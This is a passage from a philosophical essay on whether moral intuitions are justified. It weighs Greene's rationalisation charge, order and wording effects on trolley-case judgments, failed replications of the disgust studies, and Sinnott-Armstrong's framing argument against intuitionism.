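Externalists hold that facts a person is unaware of can determine whether her belief is justified. According to the best-known version of this view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer knows nothing about that process. Internalists hold that only things a person can become aware of by reflection, such as her reasons and experiences, can justify her beliefs.

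An externalist would say that the committee member is justified in opposing the plan if her reactions to medical experiments are usually right, but not if they are usually wrong, however good her reasons sound. Internalists may think she is justified even if her reactions are usually wrong, just as they may think the cook is justified in trusting a scale she doesn't know is broken.

Her colleague's objection seems to fit internalism better, but much depends on what a person must have access to. If she had to know what caused her belief, she would lack much ordinary knowledge. Most people recognise a friend's face immediately but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick him out of a crowd. They also know that Paris is the capital of France but have forgotten who told them.

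Milder internalists require only some accessible ground. The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that how things seem to a person can be such a ground, provided she has no reason to doubt it. On his view, the committee member's strong impression that the plan is wrong gives her some justification for thinking so. She would lose that justification if she discovered that she reacts this way to everything that doctor proposes.

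So a moral judgment can be justified even if its grounds are hidden, both on externalism and on the more plausible kind of internalism. The objection still has some force, because we can call a friend's name to check whether we have recognised him, but it is less obvious how the committee member could check their judgment.

### The ungrammatical sentence

An English speaker who hears "I looked up it" knows that the sentence is wrong, while "I looked up the word", "I looked the word up" and "I looked it up" are all fine. A pronoun has to come between the verb and "up". Few speakers could state this rule, but nobody would say that this makes them unjustified in rejecting the sentence.

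Moral intuitions resemble intuitions about grammar in several ways. They are quick and firm, they extend to cases the person has never met, and children start to have them long before anyone teaches them general principles. Defenders of the moral grammar theory believe that unconscious rules produce both kinds of intuition. If so, being unable to state the rule is no more a reason to doubt a moral judgment than to doubt a grammatical one.

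But the speaker is entitled to her verdict partly because what English speakers accept largely determines what is grammatical in English, and this has no obvious counterpart in ethics. If they all started saying "I looked up it", the sentence would become correct, so a fluent speaker's reactions are almost certain to be roughly accurate. Slavery, by contrast, would be wrong even in a society where everybody approved of it. Some relativists would deny this, since they think a society's norms determine what is right there, and they can accept a closer comparison with grammar. On other views, the unconscious rules could be bad even if the moral grammar theory is true.

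Linguists can also detect mistaken intuitions. "More people have been to Paris than I have" sounds fine to many people until they try to say what it means. Linguists can check such reactions against recordings of everyday speech or a worked-out account of the grammar. In ethics, most of the available checks are further moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane warn of circular reasoning, in which we call a process reliable because it produces certain verdicts and then defend those verdicts on the ground that a reliable process produced them. We could try to avoid this by testing the process only on verdicts that nobody disputes, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun. But a process that gets the easy cases right may fail on the disputed ones.

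The contrast with grammar is weaker for some parts of moral judgment. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane think the evidence favours general abilities over a special moral faculty, because the brain networks that people use in moral judgment also serve imagination, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds. We could test a faculty that produced only moral verdicts only on morality, but we can check some of what these general abilities produce against other facts. If the committee member objects to the drug trial because she senses that the prisoners wouldn't feel free to refuse, someone can ask them. Their answers couldn't prove that the trial is wrong, but they could show whether she had read the situation correctly.

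### Responding to reasons without noticing them

Many philosophers think a justified moral judgment must also respond to the considerations that make it true. Two nurses, Maria and Joan, might both feel that a doctor is treating a patient badly without being able to say why. Maria is reacting to a drop in his voice, which happens to occur only when he is lying to patients, so she is usually right about him. Joan is reacting to the fact that he leaves out the risks when patients ask about them, and she would not object if he mentioned them. Both judgments are reliable, but only Joan's responds to what the doctor is doing wrong.

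Some evidence suggests that ordinary moral judgments can be like Joan's. People use the right temporoparietal junction, a brain area above and behind the ear, to work out what others intend. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe experiments in which disrupting this area's activity led participants to give less weight to intentions. For example, they judged a deliberate attempt to hurt someone acceptable because it failed. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity suggest that this area identifies a moral violation before the person feels any emotion. Almost everybody agrees that it matters whether someone meant to do harm, so this unconscious process seems to respond to a relevant consideration.

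The philosopher Joshua May calls such processing reasoning. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) says that people reason when they form new beliefs on the basis of old ones, even if they are unaware of doing it. For example, if a film opens with two people in separate rooms of the same home, both looking sad and angry, viewers infer that they are a couple who have just had a fight, without consciously going through the steps. May argues that people draw similar inferences about how much harm an act did, whether the agent intended it and how closely the agent was involved. He also cites a meta-analysis that pooled over 100 studies with more than 24,000 participants. It found that people judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, although the difference is small and some of the individual studies had missed it.

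A person may have reasoned her way to a verdict and be unable to say how. Kumar and May make this point in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* about people who condemn a taboo act and then run out of reasons. They add that some reasoning starts out conscious and becomes automatic with practice. But they don't count all unconscious processing as reasoning. The early stages of vision, for example, probably don't involve moving from one belief to another.

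May gives us good grounds to stop assuming that a hidden process must be a brute feeling, but he hasn't shown that the process is a good one. An employer who hears an applicant's accent and concludes that she is lazy has also formed a new belief on the basis of an old one, perhaps without noticing. Consequentialists deny that it matters in itself whether a harm is a means or a side effect, so learning that people track the distinction by inference won't reassure them. Unconscious processing can meet the requirement that Joan meets, but Joan is badly placed to know that she has met it, because she can't tell her position from Maria's by introspection.

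### Greene's charge of rationalisation

Greene argues in "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" that deontologists' emotions determine their verdicts and that they build theories to fit. He calls deontology "a kind of moral confabulation". Moral philosophers seem better placed than other people to justify their judgments because they give reasons at great length, but on Greene's view this advantage is largely an illusion for deontologists.

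He explains the idea with an imaginary friend, Alice, who goes on many dates. She describes the people she likes as brilliant or funny and the others as dull or self-absorbed. Then you notice that she has liked every date who is at least six feet four and none who is shorter. You can conclude that her talk of wit and charm is rationalisation without finding fault with any of it. You need only a factor that predicts her verdicts and grounds for thinking that this factor has no plausible connection with the reasons she gives.

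Greene argues that emotion predicts which conclusions deontologists will defend. Thomson and Kamm defend intricate accounts of rights on which one may turn the trolley but may not push the man, and people recoil from the push but not from the turn. Other philosophers defend theories of duty that require us to rescue a child drowning in front of us but not one starving abroad, and the nearby child is the one who stirs our feelings. Kant thought that masturbation violates a duty to oneself. He wrote that its wrongness strikes everyone immediately, but admitted that it was "not so easy to produce a rational demonstration" of it.

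Kant could have explained the match between feeling and theory by supposing that God gave people emotions that agree with the moral law. Greene thinks that modern deontologists need another explanation of why emotions shaped by evolution and culture should agree with truths that reason discovers independently. He finds it simpler to suppose that these deontologists are rationalising, since people readily rationalise elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers studied a patient whose brain hemispheres could not communicate directly. They showed a snow scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left, which controls speech. He picked out a picture of a shovel with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

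Greene also offers an explanation of why deontological theories take the form they do. The aversion to pushing the man feels non-negotiable, and the idea of a right captures that feeling well because a right still holds when seven people are on the track instead of five. He exempts consequentialism from this explanation because he believes that nobody can reach a distinctively consequentialist verdict without weighing costs and benefits. He admits that his whole case is speculative. It is an inference to the best explanation of what deontologists write, so it could be challenged by a better explanation.

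### Good reasons found late

A mathematician may be sure that a theorem is true years before she proves it, and her earlier conviction doesn't count against the proof. Similarly, a deontologist may find a good argument for a judgment that began as a feeling. Kleingeld (2014) objects that the rationalisation charge depends on the assumption that deontological principles have no independent justification. If they do have one, people may feel the emotions that accompany deontological verdicts because education has trained their feelings to follow their principles.

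Mihailov argues in *Is Deontology a Moral Confabulation?* that organising intuitions into a theory is wrong only if the intuitions are unreliable. This seems right, so Greene's charge of confabulation isn't enough by itself. He also needs his separate argument that deontological intuitions respond to morally irrelevant factors.

A proof can be checked line by line, but the order of events still matters for a moral theory, because its premises often get their support from the intuitions it is meant to explain. If a philosopher revises her principle each time it conflicts with an intuition, she can't treat their eventual agreement as further evidence for either.

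A theory therefore gains support if its defenders sometimes follow it against their feelings. Kant did so when he denied that one may lie to a would-be murderer to protect a friend. Greene replies that this example embarrasses today's Kantians, who try to explain it away. Thomson is a harder case for Greene because in 2008 she concluded that the passer-by may not turn the trolley, although most people feel that he may and she had long thought so herself.

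Research on confabulation also gives grounds to doubt that a reason is worthless if it didn't cause the verdict. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2019), in *Confabulating Reasons*, argues that people who confabulate are mainly trying to justify themselves, not to report what went on in their minds. Somebody who says "because he has a right to life" may be wrong about her own psychology and still have given a good reason why the push is wrong. According to Jefferson, people who have explained themselves by a principle also tend to live up to it afterwards to stay consistent, which is helpful if the principle is good and harmful if it is bad.

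### Whether deontologists are like Alice

Alice's case is convincing because height predicts *all* her verdicts. Richard Dean argues in *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* that emotion does not predict all deontological judgments. Deontologists think people should keep promises, pay their taxes and feed their children properly, and none of this involves the alarm people feel at the thought of pushing a man off a bridge. In one of Greene's own cases, you could pay a black-market surgeon to kidnap a stranger and cut out one of his eyes for you. Greene and his colleagues classed the case as impersonal, yet 97 per cent of participants rejected the option, as most deontologists would.

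That last example is weaker evidence than Dean suggests, because the classification was poor and the story may well be alarming. His wider point still holds. If Greene added disgust, guilt and other emotions to cover the remaining duties, they would often conflict, and something else would have to decide between them. Dean also observes that Kant claimed to start from general ideas about morality, such as that its requirements apply to everyone, and criticised philosophers who began from particular cases. Kant published his main discussion of specific duties twelve years after he set out the general principle. These dates fit Greene's account badly, although Kant could have known all along which duties he wanted to end up with.

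Mihailov doubts that people confabulate about strong emotions. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings misexplained their choices because the influence on them was slight and seemed irrelevant, so they had no reason to consider it. The horror of smothering one's own baby is strong and easy to understand, and a person who feels it should know why she says no. This reply is only partly successful, because people can be well aware of an aversion and still be wrong about what triggers it. They apparently made this mistake in the footbridge case, when they attributed their aversion to the touch rather than the muscular force.

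Consequentialists may rationalise as well. In Kumar and May's example, someone who wants to keep eating meat can persuade himself that animals on factory farms don't suffer, and his conclusion will then look like the result of weighing costs and benefits. Mihailov cites 1971 research in which people overestimated how much weight they had given to minor cues. Weighing many considerations at once may make it especially hard to know which of them decided the judgment. Greene's reason for exempting consequentialists has also become weaker since 2008. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, most people who approved of a sacrifice did so immediately, while hurried and distracted, so their approval can't have required much calculation.

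Most of the evidence for confabulation comes from non-philosophers, and it isn't clear how far it applies to philosophers. The students who condemned Julie and Mark often gave up their reasons within minutes, whereas theories of rights have survived decades of criticism from hostile experts. Greene thinks deontologists must show that they are exceptions to the general pattern. That is a fair demand to make of their intuitions, since there is no obvious reason why philosophical training should change what a person feels about the footbridge case. It is less fair to their theories, which other people test. But training may also make the problem worse. Kumar and May compare philosophers to lawyers, who are good at finding reasons for a position they already hold, and concede that such reasoning is prone to rationalisation.

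*On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory* (Königs 2018) asks what brain science contributes to the charge of rationalisation. Greene needs the charge because some deontologists, including Kant, don't appeal to intuitions about cases, so discrediting those intuitions wouldn't undermine their theories. But the suspicious match is between the theories and the intuitions, and anyone can see it without brain scans. Königs says that tracing the intuitions back to emotions is like predicting which men Alice will choose from the genes that made them tall, when one could simply use their height. He grants that the suspicion has some truth to it, but thinks it is hard to say how much.

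Königs is right that the scans are unnecessary, and his correction also shows how limited the charge is. Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium openly try to make their theories fit their intuitions. Finding that they have succeeded does not expose them, just as it would not expose Alice to learn that she recommends the people she enjoyed meeting. The charge has most force against a philosopher who claims to derive her conclusions from reason alone but always arrives at the verdicts she started with.

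### What confidence is worth

Even if all these replies succeed, people are still poor at identifying the grounds of their own moral judgments. Suppose, using invented figures, that a man condemns an act and sincerely cites a respectable reason. There was a 90 per cent chance that he would cite it if his verdict rested on it, and an 80 per cent chance if his verdict rested on something else, because people are so good at finding respectable reasons. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely before he spoke should now put the chance that his verdict rests on the cited reason at 90 ÷ (90 + 80), or about 53 per cent. With any similar figures, his explanation would be very weak evidence of what moved him.

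His confidence may be no better a guide, since people with strong moral opinions were as likely as anyone else to miss the reversals in the Swedish clipboard experiment. Feeling certain can also do harm by leading a person to believe she has thought enough.

However hard Maria and Joan concentrated on the doctor, they could not tell which of them was reacting to his voice. A researcher could find out by recording him with and without the drop in his voice, and with and without a mention of the risks, then playing each version to a different group of nurses. If the nurses' verdicts changed with his voice, Joan would have a reason to doubt her reaction, even if she felt sure of it.

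## Effects of order, wording and mood on moral judgments

The test on the nurses is imaginary, but psychologists have run many real experiments with the same design. If people's verdicts change with something that has no bearing on the right answer, the researchers have found a morally irrelevant factor.

A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by the wording of a case or by the order in which people read it and other cases. The circumstances of the person judging, such as a bad smell in the room, can also affect the verdict. Philosophers disagree about whether personal force matters morally, but hardly anybody thinks that a smell could make a stranger's act wrong.

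### "Saved" and "killed"

In 1993, Lewis Petrinovich and colleagues gave a version of the switch case to two samples, of 361 and 60 people. Half of each sample read that throwing the switch would result in the death of the one person on the side track, and doing nothing in the death of the five. The other half read that throwing the switch would result in the five being saved, and doing nothing in the one being saved. Both descriptions fit the same events, but people agreed more with throwing the switch when they read about saving. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of experiments on irrelevant factors, calls the effects quite large.

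People may treat "What would you do?" and "What is right?" as different questions, so it matters which one researchers ask. Demaree-Cotton (2014) therefore left a 1996 study by Petrinovich and O'Neill out of her analysis in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*

The same doubt applies to the most famous wording experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. Under the first, 200 people will be saved. The second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72 per cent favoured the first programme. Others read that under the first programme 400 people will die, which is the same outcome, and 22 per cent favoured it.

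*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this general kind, with 49,564 participants. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals' answers vary. Psychologists usually call this a medium effect. On a question that would otherwise split people evenly, it corresponds to roughly 60 per cent approving under one wording and 40 per cent under the other.

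The true effect is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. McDonald and her colleagues noticed that small studies with weak effects were scarce, and that many results only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they corrected for the missing studies, their estimate dropped to 0.22. On the same evenly divided question, that would be roughly 54 per cent against 46.

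About 85 per cent of the results in the meta-analysis came from the disease problem or close variants of it. This limits what we can learn from it about moral judgment in general, because the two programmes in that problem have the same expected number of survivors. Somebody could reasonably think that either would be acceptable and let the wording decide her choice, which would make her suggestible but wouldn't be a moral mistake.

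David Mandel has questioned whether the two wordings mean the same thing. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the first programme is better in the "saved" version than in the "die" version. This could account for part of the effect, but it doesn't fit some later results from studies of philosophers, who should have known that the numbers were exact.

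### The order of the cases

Order effects are better evidence about moral verdicts, since researchers have often asked people directly whether an act is right. In a 2008 experiment with 62 people, Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues found that 94 per cent of those who read the switch case first judged it acceptable to turn the trolley, compared with 78 per cent of those who had just read the footbridge case. Order hardly affected verdicts on pushing the man, which 48 per cent judged acceptable when they read the footbridge case first and 46 per cent when they read it second.

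Similar effects occur outside trolley cases. In a story that Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron used in 1996, Nick is selling a Mazda from a year when a third of the cars had a serious defect. The buyer, Kathy, asks which year the defective cars were made, and he lies. Participants read versions in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88 per cent judged the lie to the friend worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66 per cent of those who began with the friend. Perhaps people who had already condemned the lie to a friend saw no good reason to judge the lie to a stranger less harshly.

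According to the survey of irrelevant factors, an earlier case can make people stricter about a later one but not more lenient. Lanteri's results fit this pattern, although not every study shows it as clearly. The survey also found signs of publication bias in this research, but concluded that a real order effect would probably remain after allowing for it. The larger studies of philosophers support that conclusion.

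### Whether philosophers are immune

Philosophers who rely on intuitions about cases can reply that most participants in these experiments had never thought about trolley problems before, and that using them to test moral intuitions is like testing the reliability of X-ray diagnosis on people who have never learned to read X-rays. This reply is called the expertise defence. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich explained in 2013 that it requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and less affected by irrelevant factors.

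Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave the same moral cases in different orders to 324 philosophers, 753 academics in other fields and 1,389 people outside academia. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, they report order effects of similar size in all three groups. The order even seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. When asked afterwards whether killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect, 62 per cent of the philosophers who had read the side-effect cases first said yes, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read the others first.

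The philosophers may have answered carelessly, or few of them may have worked on these questions. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman used conditions meant to make expertise more likely to help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case. These participants took about twice as long as the rest.

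Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. They saw the switch case either first or after a case in which the agent pushes a man or drops him through a trapdoor.

| Act | Mean rating when read first | Mean rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping a man through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing a man | 5.5 | 5.2 |

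The order therefore moved the average verdict on turning the trolley from slightly good to slightly bad. It also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. The share who gave the push and the turn the same rating was 24 per cent when the switch case came first and 45 per cent when it came second.

Philosophers showed about as large an order effect as the other academics, and the instruction to reflect did not reduce it. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on trolley problems or had held a stable opinion about them before the study. Among the 99 ethics specialists with a usable comparison, the share who rated the two acts the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent. Other philosophers shifted less, but the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

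Wording affected philosophers too. In problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32 per cent when they mentioned people saved, compared with 83 and 43 per cent of other academics. Answers were closer to an even split when the problem came second, after a similar one with the opposite wording. If Mandel were right about what the wordings convey, the pattern should have been the same in either position.

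In 2012, philosophers' endorsement of the principle about means and side effects depended on the order in which they read the cases, but this effect did not appear in the new study. There, 59 per cent endorsed the principle after reading the switch case first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had changed several other things about the questionnaire, so they could not say why the results differed. It is too early to conclude that the order of examples alters the principles philosophers hold.

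Tobia and his colleagues compared judgments about what someone named Jim should do with judgments about what "you" should do. Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53 per cent thought that Jim had a duty to shoot, but only 19 per cent thought that they would have one in his place. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9 per cent saying that Jim had a duty and 36 per cent saying that they would. They were no more consistent than the non-philosophers. Demaree-Cotton thinks the change from "Jim" to "you" may be relevant, because a reader knows far more about her own motives and abilities than about Jim's. That is a fair objection to this experiment, but it doesn't apply to the experiments on order.

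The best evidence for the expertise defence comes from Alex Wiegmann and Joachim Horvath, who used moral stories to test five known biases. In one story, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that draws it towards him, but a fisherman is swimming in its path. Wiegmann and Horvath varied whether the question mentioned the people saved or the people killed. According to the course notes *Moral Knowledge Does Exist*, they concluded that expert ethicists have a real advantage over laypeople on *some* biases. They do not claim that experts are immune to every bias, and in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) they say that later work has confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings about order.

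Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their own results surprising, but still doubted that Thomson would judge the push and switch cases equivalent in one order and different in the other. They may be right, since someone who has defended a view in print for decades has more reason to stick to it than a professor filling in an online questionnaire. But if so, her published argument probably keeps her answers consistent, and her gut reaction to the switch case may be as changeable as anyone else's.

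### Disgust and cleanliness

Experiments on mood once seemed to show that a flash of disgust could make people condemn innocent behaviour. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read a particular word, such as "often". The participants then read about Dan, a student representative who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. About a third of those who felt the disgust condemned him. One explained that "it just seems like he's up to something."

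Simone Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that a foul-smelling spray or a disgusting film clip made people's moral judgments harsher. But that same year, Schnall and two other colleagues found that people judged wrongdoing less harshly after washing their hands or unscrambling sentences with words about cleanliness.

These studies were small. Wheatley and Haidt's two experiments had 45 and 63 participants, and the two cleanliness experiments had 40 and 44. Two of the four disgust experiments by Schnall and her colleagues, one using a dirty room and the other a disgusting memory, found no significant overall effect. David Johnson and colleagues later repeated several of the procedures with many more people.

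| Procedure | Participants in the original | Effect in the original | Participants in the repeats | Effect in the repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words about cleanliness | 40 | Yes | 229 and 731 | No |
| Washing hands after a disgusting film | 44 | Yes | 126 | No |
| Writing about a disgusting memory | 67 | Not overall | 478 and 934 | No |

In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the published and unpublished evidence on how disgust affects moral judgment. They found a small average effect, which was no longer significant once they corrected for publication bias, as Kumar and May report in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (2019). Kumar and May add that the original effects would not have supported much of a debunking argument anyway, because disgust might move the average rating from 5 to 15 on a 100-point scale of wrongness, and at either rating people think the act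 is more or less fine.

Joshua Knobe, a founder of experimental philosophy, contrasts two bodies of research in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025). The priming research includes claims that a dirty desk or a hot cup of coffee can transform a person's moral judgments. Knobe points out that such claims have repeatedly failed to replicate, while the research on framing still looks solid.

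These failures concern incidental disgust, which comes from something unrelated to the act, such as a smell. They don't show that disgust *at the act* has no influence on a verdict, and they don't affect the evidence from brain-damaged patients. But a debunker can no longer say that people's moral judgments change with conditions in the room. A debunker can still cite the effects of wording and order, which are real but considerably smaller than people first thought.

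### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University who also worked on the meta-analysis of wording, thinks that framing effects are enough to refute moral intuitionism. This is the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. An intuitionist might say, for instance, that anyone who understands what it is to torture a child for fun is justified in believing that it is wrong, even if she can't give an argument. Sinnott-Armstrong's case against this has four premises:

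1. If people form their moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions need support from other beliefs to be justified.
2. If moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in some circumstances, they are unreliable there.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they are.

He concludes that in those circumstances no moral intuition is justified without independent confirmation. This is not yet scepticism, because a person might be able to supply the confirmation. Someone who feels it is wrong to turn the trolley could check whether she feels the same when the case is worded differently, or whether a principle she has separate grounds to accept forbids it. But it may be hard to find grounds that don't rest on further intuitions.

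Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and attacks the second. Eyesight is subject to illusions, but we don't conclude that people need an argument before they can trust their eyes. An influence makes a process too unreliable only if it changes the answer often enough, so the size of framing effects matters as well as their existence. According to the same course notes, irrelevant factors also sway financial and medical judgments, but few people infer that intuition can never give knowledge in those fields.

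Demaree-Cotton measured the size of a framing effect as the difference between the percentages of participants who gave a particular verdict under each frame. In the Mazda story, 88 per cent thought the lie to the friend worse in one order and 66 per cent in the other. She infers a 22 per cent chance that a randomly chosen participant's answer depended on the order. Across the studies that found an effect, on average about 80 per cent of verdicts would have been the same under either frame. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of error is as high as 45 per cent, and Demaree-Cotton thinks the chance of error from framing is well below this.

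She also expects most moral beliefs to be firmer than those in her sample. The experiments mainly use strange dilemmas on which people have no settled opinion, and framing effects outside ethics shrink or vanish when people feel strongly about the subject. Kumar and May know of no evidence that wording or order can reverse people's condemnation of somebody who deliberately poisons an innocent colleague. Nobody has tested this very thoroughly, but it is hard to believe that they could.

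McDonald and colleagues object that the 80 per cent figure misuses the data. Different people read each version, so the experiments measure only the net difference between the two groups. Suppose that 25 people in 100 would approve in the first order but not the second, while 5 would do the opposite. The approval rate would differ by only 20 points, even though 30 people's verdicts would depend on the order. Demaree-Cotton's method therefore gives only the minimum share of verdicts that depend on the frame.

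Researchers can test whether framing changes a person's moral judgment by showing that person both versions of a question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that the results strengthened the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. With this method, however, people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, and others may change their minds for reasons unrelated to the frame. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), the same researchers note that relatively little attention has been paid to how stable such judgments are over time. Without knowing how often people give a different answer when asked an identical question again, we can't say how many of the changes are due to framing.

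McDonald and her colleagues also argue that the acceptable error rate varies from case to case. A mistake about an imaginary trolley harms nobody, but a mistaken moral judgment about a relative can end a friendship or divide a family. People might therefore need confirmation for important judgments even if framing affects only a few of them. This conclusion is reasonable but much weaker than Sinnott-Armstrong's original one, because it would support carefully checking certain judgments while allowing others to stand without an argument.

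It is also unclear whether learning the size of framing effects gives a person's intuition the outside support that Sinnott-Armstrong demands. Demaree-Cotton thinks it does not, because the person has only ruled out an undercutting defeater, like someone who checks that no red light is shining on an object that looks red. Evidence that framing effects are modest allows a person to go on trusting whatever made turning the trolley seem wrong, but it can't show that turning the trolley is wrong.

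### How much error a shift reveals

Both sides speak of reliability, but a stable judgment can still be wrong. An example can help us work out how much error a framing effect proves. Suppose two groups of equal size judge the same act after reading cases in different orders, and 90 per cent of the first group approve of the act, compared with 70 per cent of the second. The order does not affect whether the act is permissible, so the right answer is the same for both groups.

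| | Approve | Wrong if the act is permissible | Wrong if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Second order | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Average | 80% | 20% | 80% |

At least 20 per cent of the answers are wrong on average, whether or not the act is permissible. This equals the size of the shift, but a 20-point shift by itself guarantees an average error of only 10 per cent. If the figures had been 100 and 80 per cent, for example, everyone in the first group and 80 per cent of the second could have been right. The other 10 points in the original example come from disagreement within the groups, since at least 10 per cent of people disapproved in either order.

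The same calculation can be applied to Lanteri's data. Approval in the switch case moved from 94 to 78 per cent between the two orders, so whichever answer is right, at least 14 per cent of the verdicts were wrong on average. The shift accounts for 8 of those 14 points. Approval in the footbridge case barely moved, with 46 per cent approving in one order and 48 per cent in the other, but at least 47 per cent of those verdicts were wrong. Surprisingly, the footbridge case, which seemed immune to order effects, therefore has a minimum error rate more than three times that of the switch case.

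So a verdict's stability under framing does not measure its reliability, though Demaree-Cotton treats it as if it did when she asks whether "80% reliable" is good enough. By her method, about 98 per cent of the footbridge verdicts would have stayed the same, yet at most 53 per cent of them can be correct. Framing effects are also a poor basis for Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion. For framing alone to guarantee an error rate of 45 per cent, without counting disagreement, a frame would have to move approval by 90 points, and no experiment has found a shift close to that size.

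All this assumes that the act is permissible either for everyone or for no one, and that participants understood the question in the same way. A relativist who thinks two participants can disagree without either being mistaken would reject the calculation for the footbridge case. She would find it harder to reject when the order of the cases shifts people's judgments, unless she also thinks that what is right for a person depends on what that person has just read.

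### When one case sheds light on the next

Some order effects may not be distortions. A teacher who marks a weak essay after an excellent one may notice faults she would otherwise have missed. Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed in 2014 that something similar happens with trolley cases.

In the switch case, turning the trolley has two independent effects: it saves the people on the main track and endangers the man on the side track. If the trolley broke down just after the turn, the people would be saved and nobody would die. A reader can therefore concentrate on the rescue and may give little thought to the man. She can't do this in the footbridge case, because the trolley stops only by hitting the man. If she reads that case first, she is already thinking about the killing when she reaches the switch case, and so notices the killing there too. This would explain why reading about the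 push first lowers approval of the turn, while reading about the turn first has much less effect on verdicts about the push.

If this theory is correct, people who read the footbridge case first may judge turning the trolley with a fuller view of what it involves. The death of the man on the side track is certainly relevant. The order effect would then be a sign that people respond to moral considerations once they notice them, as we would want from a reliable process.

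The theory doesn't remove the error, however. If turning the trolley is wrong, many of those who read the switch case first missed something that should have changed their verdict. If it is permissible, reading about the push led some people to give the man's death too much weight. The theory may help to explain the mistake, but we would need a moral argument to decide which group made it. The theory is also less reassuring for philosophers than it first appears, because most of those in the 2015 study already knew both cases. They could compare the cases whichever they read first, yet the order still affected their ratings.

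### Stable disagreement

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe reanalysed a survey from many countries that asked whether people could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens. Overall, 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no, and the split did not differ significantly between regions of the world. Like the footbridge case above, this result shows that stable answers can be wrong, because about half of the participants are wrong whichever answer is correct.

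Knobe infers that instability does not explain most of the conflict among philosophical intuitions. When one group of people finds a question confusing, other groups tend to find it confusing in the same way. He cites a study by Toni Adleberg and colleagues of fourteen cases, including the trolley problem and a case about a magistrate and a mob, in which philosophers had suspected differences between men and women. Only one case showed a difference, and it was not about morality. Outside circumstances also appear to have little effect. In a large replication project, 90 per cent of studies that varied the text of a case replicated, but almost none of the studies that varied the participant's surroundings have.

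Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call this picture of the research radically misleading. They collected 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report differences between groups. Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, replies that even those studies show surprising similarity between groups, because a difference can be statistically significant while the overall pattern stays the same.

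Both descriptions fit the research on trolley cases. In the 42-country survey, support for sacrifice varied by region, but the switch was more popular than the push everywhere. That agreement gives some support to the view that the two cases differ, but it doesn't help establish whether the push is permissible, since people's answers to that question depend partly on where they live.

Knobe interprets framing effects as stable too. He says he has three intuitions about the disease problem: that the safe programme is right in the version about saving people, that the gamble is right in the version about deaths, and that the answer must be the same in both. They can't all be true, but he still has all three, just as people still see a visual illusion after learning how it works.

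This describes the wording effect well, since that effect persists even when people know about it, but it is less convincing for the order effect. Knobe himself says that a test for instability gives everyone exactly the same question and varies something else. Order studies do this when they ask everyone about the switch case after only some have read about a push. Many of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants had one intuition about the switch case, which depended on what they had read a minute earlier, rather than two firm intuitions they could compare.

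People can guard against order effects to some extent by considering the cases in both orders before reaching a verdict, and by giving less weight to a verdict that changes. This check won't settle the disagreement over the footbridge case, because most people who approve of the push and people who condemn it will still disagree whatever order they read the cases in.

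## The argument that deontological intuitions deserve less trust

Order effects do little to discredit deontological intuitions in particular, because they change verdicts on turning the trolley more than verdicts on pushing the man. A critic of deontology needs to identify an irrelevant factor that leads people to reject pushing but does not similarly influence consequentialist verdicts. Greene and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who both favour utilitarianism, think the experiments reveal such a factor.

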